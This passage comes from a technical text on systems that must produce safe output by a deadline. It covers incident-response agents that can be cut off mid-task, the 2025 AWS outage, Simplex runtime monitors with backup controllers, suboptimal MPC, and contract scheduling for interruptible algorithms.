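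Both 512-token answers would count as wrong on an exam, but DeepSeek-R1's is more dangerous because it gives a single wrong answer and no sign that a doctor should keep looking. Qwen3's list still included the true cause, so a doctor who received it as a range of possible causes would know to investigate further.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, trained models on medical reasoning and found that accuracy rose with longer reasoning up to about 4,000 tokens, then levelled off or fell. They also forced models to continue by replacing the end of their reasoning with the word "Wait". This helped little overall and turned some correct answers into wrong ones, because models sometimes recalled false medical facts when they reconsidered. The useful amount of reasoning varies widely between models, so designers need to measure it for the one they plan to use.

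At 100 tokens per second, 512 tokens take about 5 seconds and 4,000 take 40. Either would fit within a triage interview of several minutes, though perhaps not if many patients share the server. The exam questions also supplied all the facts at the start, whereas a triage assessment may be unfinished because nobody has yet measured the patient's blood pressure, and more reasoning cannot replace that measurement.

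## Incident response: stopping an agent between actions

An AI agent responding to a computer incident changes the system directly, for example by restarting a failed service, blocking an intruder or restoring a database from a backup. Its output at the cut-off is therefore the state it leaves the system in, whatever its written report contains.

Stopping an agent between actions can leave a system in a worse state than the agent found it. Suppose two database servers are running slowly, and an agent upgrades them one after the other to a version that fixes the problem but can't exchange data with the old one. If the agent stops after upgrading the first server, the database no longer works at all. Stopping while the agent was still reading logs would not have caused this damage, because reading logs doesn't change the servers.

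### Making actions safe to stop

The simplest protection is to choose idempotent actions, which have the same effect however many times the agent performs them. If the agent is stopped while waiting for a confirmation, whoever takes over can't tell whether its last command worked. They can safely repeat "set the number of servers to five", but repeating "add two servers" may leave two servers too many. Replacing a password isn't idempotent either, because doing it again cancels the new password, which other servers may already be using. Engineers can make such actions safe to repeat by numbering each request and having the receiver ignore numbers it has already handled.

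A checkpoint is a saved record of how far the work has got. The agent should write one before each action, stating what it is about to do, and another afterwards with the result. If only the first exists, the action may or may not have happened, and whoever takes over has to inspect the system to find out. If the agent records only results, the checkpoints won't show an action that the cut-off interrupted.

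With an all-or-nothing commit, a group of changes takes effect together or not at all. For example, the agent can prepare a new configuration while the old one keeps running, then switch to it in a single step. Stopping the agent during preparation wastes some work but breaks nothing. Most databases offer this for changes to their own records. However, an incident often involves a firewall, a database and several servers, and usually no single commit covers them all.

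In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga for jobs that are too long for one commit. They were concerned with database transactions that lock records for hours and make everyone else wait. A saga splits the job into short transactions T₁ to Tₙ and pairs each one, except the last, with a compensating transaction C that undoes its effect. Either all the transactions run, or the system gets as far as some step j and then works backwards:

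T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Compensation doesn't always restore the original state. Cancelling a hotel booking frees the room, but it doesn't bring back a customer the hotel turned away in the meantime.

Undoing work also takes time, which the agent has to reserve. Suppose it has used 50 s of its 90 s, and undoing everything so far would take 20 s. The next action takes 15 s and would take another 10 s to undo. Doing it and then undoing everything would end at 95 s, so the agent should start the action only if it would be acceptable to stop with that action in place. If the cut-off comes without warning, the agent can't undo anything, so a separate program has to read the checkpoints and run the compensating actions.

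Undoing completed steps suits repairs better than containment. The compensating action for isolating a compromised server is to reconnect it, which lets the intruder back in. Garcia-Molina and Salem also described forward recovery, where the system resumes from a saved point and finishes the remaining steps. Forward recovery is usually the better choice once an agent has started to shut an intruder out.

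Finally, some changes can expire unless someone renews them. On Juniper's routers, an engineer can apply new settings on trial, and the router returns to the old ones after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the change. An engineer who accidentally cuts off their own connection only has to wait. Whether expiry is safe depends on the state it leaves the system in. An agent's administrator rights and any extra servers it rents should expire, but a block on an intruder should stay until a person removes it, because it might otherwise lapse when nobody is watching.

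### A 90-second example

Suppose an intruder has taken over the server that handles an online pharmacy's orders. The intruder has also copied the server's password for the customer database and could use it from another machine on the network. An agent has 90 s to isolate the server (5 s), start a standby server and move the traffic to it (35 s), and replace the password (30 s).

| Agent stops after | Online orders | Intruder's access |
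|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Working | Controls the server and can read the customer database |
| Isolating the server (5 s) | Stopped | Has lost the server, but the copied password still works |
| Moving the traffic (40 s) | Working | The copied password still works |
| Replacing the password (70 s) | Working | None |

Stopping the agent after the first step leaves the pharmacy unable to take online orders and its database still exposed. Stopping it during the last step can break the service again if it has cancelled the old password but not yet given the standby server the new one.

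The agent can lock the intruder out of the database much sooner by suspending the old account, which takes about a second, and creating the new one later. It can also finish all its preparations before it moves any customers.

| Step | Finished at | State if the agent stops here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show visitors a page with a phone number for urgent orders, suspend the old database account and isolate the server | 5 s | Online orders paused, intruder shut out |
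| 2. Create a new database account and start the standby server with it | 55 s | The same, with an unused standby running |
| 3. Place a test order on the standby | 65 s | The same, with the standby tested |
| 4. Move visitors to the standby | 67 s | Online orders working, intruder shut out |

It is now acceptable to stop the agent at any point after step 1, although an early stop is inconvenient. Stopping partway through step 1 would still be dangerous, because that step changes three separate systems. Ordinary code should therefore carry out step 1, and the cut-off should stop the agent but not this code. The same code can run as the fallback if the agent hasn't acted in time. In imprecise computation, step 1 is known as the mandatory part of the task. It isolates the server but leaves it on, because switching it off would erase its memory, which investigators may need.

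If everything goes well, the new sequence stops online orders for 62 s instead of 35 s. A pharmacy with a phone line can easily accept this, but an ambulance dispatch centre might not. The centre could instead start a standby with a new database account, move the calls across, and only then shut the intruder out. If the agent were stopped partway, dispatch would keep working but the intruder would still be inside, so this sequence is acceptable only if someone can take over quickly.

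### The handover note

A person or another agent has to continue from wherever the first agent stopped, and needs to know four things. If the cut-off in the pharmacy example comes after 40 s, during step 2, the note might contain the following:

- Done: at 14:02:05, the phone-order page went up, the old database account was suspended and the server was isolated. The code confirmed all three changes.
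- Not done: there has been no test order, and visitors still see the phone-order page. Nobody has checked whether the intruder reached other servers.
- Uncertain: the agent requested a new database account at 14:02:31 and received no reply. Check whether the account exists before requesting another.
- Will expire: the agent's administrator rights end at 14:15, and the standby server shuts down at 15:02 unless someone renews it. The isolation does not expire.

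The note needs a separate "Uncertain" heading for that request. If it lists the account as done, the successor may start a standby server that can't reach the database, and if it lists the account as not done, they may create a duplicate.

The handover note has to be ready before the cut-off, so the system should update it after every action. Ordinary code can assemble the note from the checkpoints in milliseconds. A language model that writes 100 tokens per second would need 3 seconds for a 300-token note, which may be too long. The system should stay in its safe state until someone accepts the handover.

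### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 October 2025, a fault in conventional automation, not an AI agent, caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* confirms that a delayed process applied an outdated plan, but that plan alone did not cause the outage.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A component called the Planner regularly writes new plans for which addresses to use, and three independent Enactors put the plans into effect. The failure in the Northern Virginia region happened in this order:

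1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and started to apply it to a list of endpoints (the names that programs connect to). It then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor, still relying on its original check, overwrote the newer plan for the main regional endpoint with its old one.
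5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now in use. This removed every address for the endpoint and left the system in an inconsistent state, in which no Enactor could apply another plan.

Programs could not make new connections to DynamoDB through that endpoint. The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had to repair the records by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m.

The first Enactor's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time the Enactor acted. A safer design combines the check with the action, so the command becomes "apply plan 100 only if the plan in use is older than plan 100". A clean-up that could not delete a plan in use would also have stopped this chain of events. AWS switched off both components worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans before switching them back on.

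The outage then spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical machine and renews it with a check every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a machine without a lease. This is a sensible state for a system to be in after a lease expires.

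Recovery was harder because, when DynamoDB returned, so many machines needed new leases that attempts timed out before the software could complete them, and the retries joined the queue. Suppose the software can set up 50 leases a second, each attempt times out after five minutes, and 40,000 machines apply at once. Only 15,000 get a lease in time. If the software then keeps working through the other 25,000 expired requests, its answers all arrive too late. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. At 4:14 a.m. its engineers began limiting new work and restarting some of the management hosts, which cleared the queues. By 5:28, three hours after the original fault was fixed, every machine had a lease.

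Two other fallbacks went wrong. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, automatically remove servers that fail a health check. Some healthy new servers failed the checks because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, so the automation took working capacity out of service until engineers disabled part of it at 9:36 a.m. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way, which resembles the output contract's limit on consecutive fallbacks. The customer support site was set up to bypass an account-checking system only if that system didn't respond. This time the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't start and legitimate customers couldn't open support cases.

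### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A cautious fallback can stop damage from spreading, but people lose the service while the fallback is in place. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs most of the world's websites, warned of two critical flaws and told users to prepare for a patch, which came the next day. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a server without logging in. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that several governments took websites offline before the patch was available.

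Operators who couldn't patch yet had few reliable options between leaving their website exposed (failing open) and taking it offline (failing closed). In *PHP2Shell*, the blogger Michael Tsai (2026) collected suggestions such as blocking certain kinds of file upload, but also quoted a PHP developer who said that only upgrading would work.

Many organisations chose to take services offline in response to a PHP vulnerability. The Wikimedia Foundation shut down several systems until it could patch them safely, and some users briefly lost access to parts of Wikipedia (阿利恩 Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). In Japan, the railway company JR West suspended about 60 group websites, JR Shikoku passengers couldn't look up train information online, and the airline Skymark stopped accepting refund and change requests (钱, 2026, *PHP重大漏洞致日本多网站暂停服务*).

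The most serious case was at SoftBank, a Japanese mobile operator, which suspended its emergency alerts during maintenance to deal with the flaws. Customers would not receive earthquake and tsunami warnings or evacuation notices (Reuters, *Japan to simulate cyberattacks as PHP flaws roil global internet*, 2026). The alerts stopped at 6:47 a.m. on 23 October, more than a day after the patch came out. Earthquake and tsunami warnings returned at 9:25 a.m. on 25 October, almost 51 hours later, and SoftBank expected to restore the rest on 26 October (春夏冬, *ソフトバンク、緊急速報メールを一時停止 PHPの欠陥に対応、地震・津波は再開*, 2026). If an earthquake for which the warnings matter happens once every two years, the chance of one during a gap of that length is about 0.3%.

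NTT Docomo, a rival operator, used a narrower fallback. It suspended evacuation notices and the national government's J-Alert messages but kept earthquake warnings running, according to ケータイ Watch's *ドコモ「エリアメール」がPHP対応で一部停止、Jアラートや避難情報対象・地震速報は継続* (2026). Differences between the two companies' systems may explain this. Operators can still prepare for a narrow shutdown by running the most important functions separately from the rest, which is difficult to arrange during an incident.

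The attacks developed more slowly than officials had feared. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the public announcement and millions by the following day. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency said the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers configured to be easy targets, but there was no known public report of a successful attack on a real system (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government.

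In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't settle the question, partly because sites that were offline or already patched couldn't be attacked through these flaws. Operators also had to decide before they knew how hard the flaws were to exploit. If an hour offline costs a shop $5,000 and a break-in would cost it $1 million, going offline is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in is above 0.5% per hour. A reasonable operator could have estimated a higher chance than that on the day of the announcement.

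The estimate should change as evidence arrives, and it drops sharply once the operator installs the patch. An agent that takes a service offline should therefore record what must happen before the service can return, and who will check. Without this record, a shutdown meant to last a few hours can continue after the reason for it has gone.

### Benchmarks for incident-response agents

Benchmarks have mostly measured whether an agent solves the problem. IBM's ITBench (2025) gives agents realistic tasks in IT operations, security compliance and cost management. Agents built on the models of the time resolved 13.8% of the scenarios about keeping services running. Those models are now well out of date, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents' abilities.

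Microsoft's AIOpsLab (2025) introduces faults into working cloud services and tests whether agents can detect, locate, explain or repair them. For repairs, it checks the state of the whole system, not just the faulty part, because an agent can break one service while fixing another. ExCyTIn-Bench (2025), also from Microsoft, has agents search security logs to answer questions about an attack. These agents only read data, so they can't leave a system half repaired.

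AIOpsLab's check comes closest to scoring the state at a timeout, because it examines the system itself rather than the agent's account of it. But it grades a repair only as pass or fail, so an agent that runs out of time before changing anything gets the same result as one that has just taken down a second service.

Suppose two agents each resolve 60 of 100 incidents in time. Of the 40 that the first agent leaves unfinished, 38 end in an acceptable state, with the intruder shut out and a basic service running. Only 10 of the second agent's 40 do. Both have a success rate of 60%, but the first leaves an unacceptable state in 2% of incidents and the second in 30%.

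## Guaranteeing an output with a monitor and a backup controller

Engineers usually can't prove that a large neural network will produce a safe output on time, but they can build a system that stays safe when the network fails to do so. The Simplex architecture, a long-established design, pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified backup, and a runtime monitor selects which of them controls the machine. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

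*The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented the Simplex architecture as a way to introduce new control software while a system is running. Lui Sha, one of the group, described it again in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) treats it as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

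*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. Engineers have verified a slow sorting method, Bubble Sort, but not a faster, more complicated one. The system starts a timer and runs the fast method, which can rearrange the items but can't change, add or delete any. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm that it is in order. If the check fails or the timer runs out, Bubble Sort sorts the list, so the result is always correct.

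For the result to also be on time, the timer must leave enough time for the check and the backup. If the deadline is 100 ms, the check takes 1 ms, and Bubble Sort takes at most 60 ms, the timer must be set to at most 39 ms.

Commands to a machine are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no test for whether a steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check where the command would lead. Each control cycle has four steps:

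1. Both controllers read the sensors and calculate a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the capable controller's command would produce.
3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from that state, the machine carries out the capable controller's command.
4. If it couldn't, or if no command has arrived in time, the machine carries out the backup's command.

A command that passes the monitor may still be poor, but the backup can recover from it. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws originally developed for the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions the secondary one can handle.

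### The switching condition

The monitor has to hand over control before the machine becomes unsafe, while the backup can still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all the safety limits, and recoverable if the backup, starting from there, can keep the machine within those limits from then on. A robot moving at 2 m/s towards a wall 5 cm away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable.

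Suppose the backup can brake the robot at b = 2 m/s². From a speed of v = 2 m/s, it needs v²/2b = 1 m to stop. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 s, and handing over takes another 0.1 s. The capable controller can therefore stay in control for T = 0.2 s after it passes a check, and in the worst case it spends that time accelerating towards the wall at a = 1 m/s². The robot then covers vT + aT²/2 before the backup takes over, and reaches a speed of v + aT. The capable controller can stay in control only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

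d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

This comes to 0.42 + 1.21 = 1.63 m. If the monitor waited until the wall was 1 m away, the robot could hit it at 1.6 m/s.

| Change to the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.63 m |
| Handing over takes 0.3 s | 2.32 m |
| The backup brakes at only 1 m/s² | 2.84 m |
| The robot moves at 3 m/s | 3.18 m |

A stronger backup therefore gives the capable controller more freedom as well as making the robot safer.

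Assuming the worst case is often too pessimistic, because the monitor has access to the capable controller's proposed command. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses that command to predict the state one control period ahead, and switches to the backup controller if that state is outside the safe region. If the proposed command keeps the robot's speed at 2 m/s, and the robot follows it until the handover is complete, 1.4 m is enough.

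Most machines are too complicated for a formula this simple. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common method of computing the recoverable region in advance and shrinking it by the furthest the state can move in one time step. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* instead calculates every state a car could reach over a short period, while the car is driving. The backup takes over if any of these states overlaps with an obstacle or with the possible positions of another vehicle.

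A monitor that calculates during the drive has a deadline too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions designs that use a stored safe profile if the check times out. An unfinished check has to count as a failed one, or a slow monitor would let unsafe commands through.

### Watchdog timers and switching back

The monitor can also freeze, which a watchdog timer can detect. The timer is a countdown that a program must restart at regular intervals. If it reaches zero, a separate circuit starts the backup or reboots the computer. As with the leases described earlier, the monitor should restart the countdown only after completing a check.

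The switching condition should account for the length of the countdown. Suppose the robot's monitor approves a command, restarts a 0.5 s countdown and then freezes. The backup takes over 0.6 s later, so T is 0.6 s and the robot needs 3.07 m instead of 1.63 m. A shorter countdown reduces this distance, but one barely longer than the normal 0.1 s cycle will trigger the backup whenever a cycle runs slightly late.

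Returning control to the capable controller needs a stricter test than taking it away. If the monitor returned control as soon as the switching condition held again, the capable controller might steer back towards the wall, and control could pass back and forth several times a second. Rapid switching can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* therefore keeps the backup in control for a minimum "dwell time", long enough for the machine to settle.

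If the monitor switched to the backup because the capable controller was late, the machine's stability doesn't show that the delays are over. The capable controller can keep running during the dwell time with its commands ignored, and the monitor can wait for a series of them to arrive on time before switching back.

### Failures that affect both controllers

The backup is useful only if it keeps working when the capable controller fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the capable controller. If both controllers and the monitor run on one operating system, a crash can stop all three. Sha describes putting the backup on a separate programmable chip, where faults in the operating system can't affect it.

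Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) designed a backup controller that can keep a machine safe while its whole computer restarts. The controller needs to send only one new command after each restart, but the machine must be able to follow the last command safely until the computer is running again. Restarting can be a sensible response to a crash because it clears many unknown faults and has a predictable result.

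Separate computers don't help if the controllers share a faulty sensor. If the sensor reports that the wall is 5 m away when it is 1 m away, neither the monitor nor the backup will react. Physical wear can also make the switching condition wrong. If the robot's braking weakens from 2 to 1.2 m/s² and the monitor still hands over to the backup 1.63 m from the wall, the robot can hit the wall at 1.4 m/s.

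A monitor also can't catch problems it doesn't check for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. With a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission, it completed 73%.

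The new monitor's 30 remaining failures were mostly due to the backup. The backup had taken over in all 30 but couldn't keep the mission from failing, and 24 of them involved a driving-safety failure. It could only follow its lane and slow down, which often wasn't enough in dense traffic.

### Stopping an optimiser early

Some controllers choose their commands by optimisation, which can take an unpredictable amount of time. In model predictive control, the controller plans the next N moves, carries out the first one, and plans again from the new state. It looks for the plan that minimises a combined measure of things like distance from the target and effort. The usual proofs of stability assume that it finds the best plan every time.

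Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, showed that under mild conditions the controller doesn't need to find the optimal plan to keep the system stable. It can take the previous plan, remove the move it has just made, and add one at the end. It can then use this shifted plan or any feasible plan whose objective value is no higher.

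Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011), in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*, set out a version of the argument. The cost of a plan is

V = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1}) + V_f(x_N)

where ℓ is the cost of being in state x and making move u, and V_f is a charge for the final state. Shifting the plan removes the first term, ℓ(x₀, u₀). It also adds the cost of one more move at the end and changes the final charge. The designer chooses V_f so that it always falls by at least the cost of that extra move. The shifted plan therefore costs at most V − ℓ(x₀, u₀).

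Suppose the current plan costs 100 and its first move accounts for 12. The shifted plan then costs at most 88. If the optimiser has found a plan that costs 85 by the cut-off, the controller can use it, even if the best possible plan costs 70. If the optimiser has found nothing below 88, the controller uses the shifted plan. Either way, the cost falls in every cycle, which brings the system towards its target.

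The guarantee needs these conditions:

- The system starts with a feasible plan, meaning one that respects every limit and ends in a chosen region around the target.
- From anywhere in that region, some permitted move keeps the system inside it and reduces V_f by at least the cost of the move.
- The cost of a move grows with the distance from the target and the size of the move.
- Each new plan is feasible and costs no more than the shifted plan.
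- Very close to the target, the plan also costs no more than V_f for the current state. Otherwise a system that had reached its target could follow an old plan that leads away and back again.
- The model predicts the next state correctly.

Pannocchia and colleagues place no requirement on how the optimiser works. A neural network could therefore propose plans while ordinary code checks each one against the shifted plan. Pek and Althoff's car uses a similar idea when it carries fail-safe trajectories over from one cycle to the next.

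In practice the last condition never holds exactly. A gust of wind can push a drone away from its predicted position, and the shifted plan may then perform worse than expected or break a limit. Pannocchia and colleagues proved that the system remains stable under small enough disturbances and measurement errors, given a further continuity assumption about the set of feasible plans. However, Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, note that some forms of model predictive control have no such guarantee. A large disturbance or a new obstacle on its path can leave the system with no feasible plan, so it still needs a separate fallback.

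The controller can also break the guarantee by using the optimiser's unfinished work. Many optimisers pass through plans that violate limits on the way to a good one, so only a complete plan that has passed the checks should replace the shifted plan. Even then, the system is guaranteed only to approach its target, and it may do so slowly.

### Certificates that expire

A safety certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the current controller will keep a machine safe, starting from its current state. Software often checks only whether the certificate is valid, which isn't enough when a replacement certificate takes time to compute. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives the example of a certificate with 19 ms left when the next one takes 20 ms to prepare. The current one is still valid, but it may expire before the new one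 is ready.

Malik's method converts a safety margin into a minimum time remaining. If a car has 2 m of spare distance and the gap can close at no more than 4 m/s, the certificate lasts at least half a second. If the fastest closing speed depends on the margin h, the time remaining is at least

Φ = ∫ ds/α(s), from the smallest allowed margin to h

where α(s) is the fastest rate at which a margin of size s can shrink. Engineers do the difficult mathematics in advance, so the running system only has to evaluate a short formula.

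The scheduler uses two thresholds. Suppose it checks the time remaining on the current certificate every 5 ms, and a new certificate takes at most 20 ms, including checking and handover. The scheduler requests a new certificate when 30 ms remain, which allows two extra checking intervals. If 5 ms or less remain at any check, it switches to the fallback. It accepts a new certificate only if it will last longer than one checking interval.

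If the new certificate is late, the fallback starts before the old one expires, so the delay interrupts normal operation but doesn't make the machine unsafe. This holds only if the fallback is safe from every state in which the switch could happen, which engineers must verify in advance. The proof also assumes that switching takes no time. If it takes 10 ms, the fallback has to start when 15 ms remain. Malik's fallback is permanent, so a designer who wants the machine to resume normal operation must add a rule for switching back.

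Malik tested the method on a simulated car following another, with assumed delays of 10, 50 and 100 ms for a new certificate. The method kept the car at a safe distance in every case, but two simpler schedulers that reacted only to the distance between the cars did not always do so. A method that repeatedly simulated the next moments of the drive was equally safe but took 121 microseconds per check on a small ARM processor, compared with 2 microseconds for Malik's formula.

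The formula for this example is less secure than the general method. It assumes that the closing speed stays below a limit that falls as the cars get closer. At that limit, with 1 m of spare distance, the formula gives 0.21 s. But the example permits the car in front to then brake at 6 m/s² while the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s², which would use up the spare distance in 0.16 s. A real system would need proof that the car behind can always stay below the limit.

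### Slow language models above fast controllers

A language model that takes seconds to answer can't make decisions that are due every few milliseconds. It can, however, choose settings for a fast controller, which keeps using the last settings it received until new ones arrive. (Running a fast model and a slow one in parallel is a related approach.)

Zakerian (2026), in *When Do LLM Agents Help*, tested this arrangement on a scheduler that assigns computing tasks from self-driving cars to roadside servers. Ordinary code assigns every task, putting urgent ones first. A small Claude model adjusts the code's settings after each group of 40 tasks. In a live test, 27 calls to the model took 3.0 s on average, and 5% took longer than 4.3 s. Zakerian concluded that replies would often arrive too late for their intended group, so the scheduler must be able to continue with its old settings.

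The model made no significant difference under steady load or when a server failed. During a sudden surge of urgent tasks, it raised the share completed on time from 75.7% to 76.3%, or about one extra task in 190. With perfect knowledge of the future, the figure would have been about 83%. The simulations used stored replies, so the benefit could be even smaller in real use, where the system would have to wait 3 s for each reply.

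A system can also avoid starting work that won't finish in time. *Strategic Evaluation of Planning Strategies for LLM Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (de Curtò and de Zarzà, 2026) simulates a controller that asks 40 electricity customers to reduce their demand when the network is overloaded. The controller can use four planning methods of different speeds. If a method needs more time than is available, a "deadline gate" substitutes a faster one. With deadlines of 2 s and 4 s, the controller made nine late planning decisions per simulated day without the gate and none with it.

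Those results used fixed running times that de Curtò and de Zarzà assigned to each method. When they measured real calls to Llama 3.3 on a shared server, the median was 2.46 s, but 5% of calls took more than 23.68 s. A gate that relied on the median would approve these calls for a 4 s deadline. If delays were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of nine calls took longer than 23.68 s. The gate should therefore use a time that the model rarely exceeds, and the system still needs a fallback for when the model does exceed it.

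The gate can be very simple. In 144 further simulated scenarios, de Curtò and de Zarzà compared a statistical model for choosing a method with a rule that chose the slower search method if its assumed run time of 5.5 s fitted within the deadline, and step-by-step planning otherwise. The rule did just as well, even though the statistical model also excluded methods that would be late.

For driving, Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, had a language model choose a course of action several seconds ahead. The system stores the choice as a forecast with an expiry time, a fallback action, and conditions such as a minimum gap to the car in front. At every step, it reuses the forecast only if all four of these are true:

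- The forecast hasn't expired.
- The traffic hasn't changed too much from what the forecast predicted.
- Every condition that must stay true is still true.
- No condition for abandoning the forecast has occurred.

If any check fails, the car takes the fallback action and the system requests a new forecast.

Qiu and Schotten calculated an "effective lag" by subtracting the time each forecast could be reused from the model's average call time. With GPT-5.4 mini, the lag fell from 3.07 s for one-second forecasts to −0.01 s for four-second ones. Calls took about 4 s in both cases, so the improvement came from reusing each forecast for longer. Because the calculation uses an average, a forecast can still expire before a slow call finishes.

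In the four-second test, the car travelled an average of 76 m during one forecast, so its safety depended on the checks. Longer forecasts also slowed the car, from an average of 73 km/h with one-second forecasts to 50 km/h with twelve-second ones.

The car had no collisions in these tests, but they consisted of only ten simulated drives of 20 steps each. The same model also had no collisions when it chose every action directly, so the tests don't show that stored forecasts make driving safer. The main version also called a language model at every step to decide how to apply the forecast, and that call could be late too. In a version where ordinary code applied the forecasts and checks, GPT-5.4 mini again had no collisions, but another model, Qwen3, crashed in one of ten drives.

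## Building models that can be stopped at any point

Engineers can make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer contracts and keeping the last finished answer. In 1991 Russell and Zilberstein suggested contracts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and so on, which finish after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. The worst moment to stop is just before a contract finishes, because the system has spent the time but doesn't yet have its answer.

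| Stopped just before | Longest finished contract | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 s | 3 |
| 7 s | 2 s | 3.5 |
| 15 s | 4 s | 3.75 |
| 31 s | 8 s | 3.875 |

A stop just before 15 s leaves the answer from the 4 s contract. The system has spent another 8 s on the contract it didn't finish and 3 s on the two shorter ones, whose answers it no longer needs. In general, the contract of length 2^k finishes at 2^(k+1) − 1, and the longest one finished before then has length 2^(k−1). The ratio is

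(2^(k+1) − 1) / 2^(k−1) = 4 − 1/2^(k−1)

which approaches 4 as the runs lengthen but never reaches it. A system stopped at time t therefore has an answer at least as good as a contract of length t/4 would give, provided that longer contracts never give worse answers. Put another way, a computer four times as fast would make up for not knowing the cut-off in advance.

Making each contract twice as long as the last gives the lowest ratio. If each contract is b times as long as the one before, the ratio approaches b²/(b − 1), which is 4 for b = 2 but 4.5 for both b = 1.5 and b = 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing proved that no sequence of contracts on one processor can achieve a ratio below 4. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adds that, under mild assumptions, only doubling schedules achieve a ratio of 4.

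The designer can still choose the length of the first contract. Until it finishes, the system has no answer and needs a fallback, so a first contract of 10 ms is safer than one of 1 s. The choice also helps if the designer can guess when the cut-off will come. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) studies this problem for guesses that may be wrong. Suppose the cut-off will probably come after 12 s. If the first contract is 1 s, the longest contract finished by then is 4 s. If the first is 0.75 s, a 6 s contract finishes at 11.25 s. Even if the guess is wrong, the ratio stays below 4 once the first contract has finished.

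The conversion is worthwhile only if the contract algorithm is much faster than an interruptible one. In the earlier table of performance profiles, the contract algorithm was twice as fast. At that speed, the converted algorithm does about as well as the interruptible one just after a contract finishes, because about half the total time has gone into that contract, and it does worse the rest of the time.

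Parallel processors reduce the loss. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, proved that the best possible ratio for m processors is

(m + 1)^((m+1)/m) / m

An algorithm that must be told its running time in advance can be made interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer time limits, called contracts. With m processors, the processors take turns to start contracts, each (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before, or about 1.7 times for two processors. If the system is interrupted, it returns the result of the longest contract it has finished. In the worst case, the total time elapsed is 4 times the length of that contract for one processor, 2.6 times for two and 1.9 times for four.

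A medical system may have to assess several conditions at once. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) proved the best possible ratio for any number of problems and processors. For three conditions on one processor, it is 9.5. This ratio compares the system with an ideal one that knows both the cut-off and the one condition the doctor will ask about. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz, 2018) points out that this comparison is unfair if the doctor needs all three answers. Compared with an ideal system that divides its time equally among the conditions, the ratio is 3.2.

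### A small model followed by larger ones

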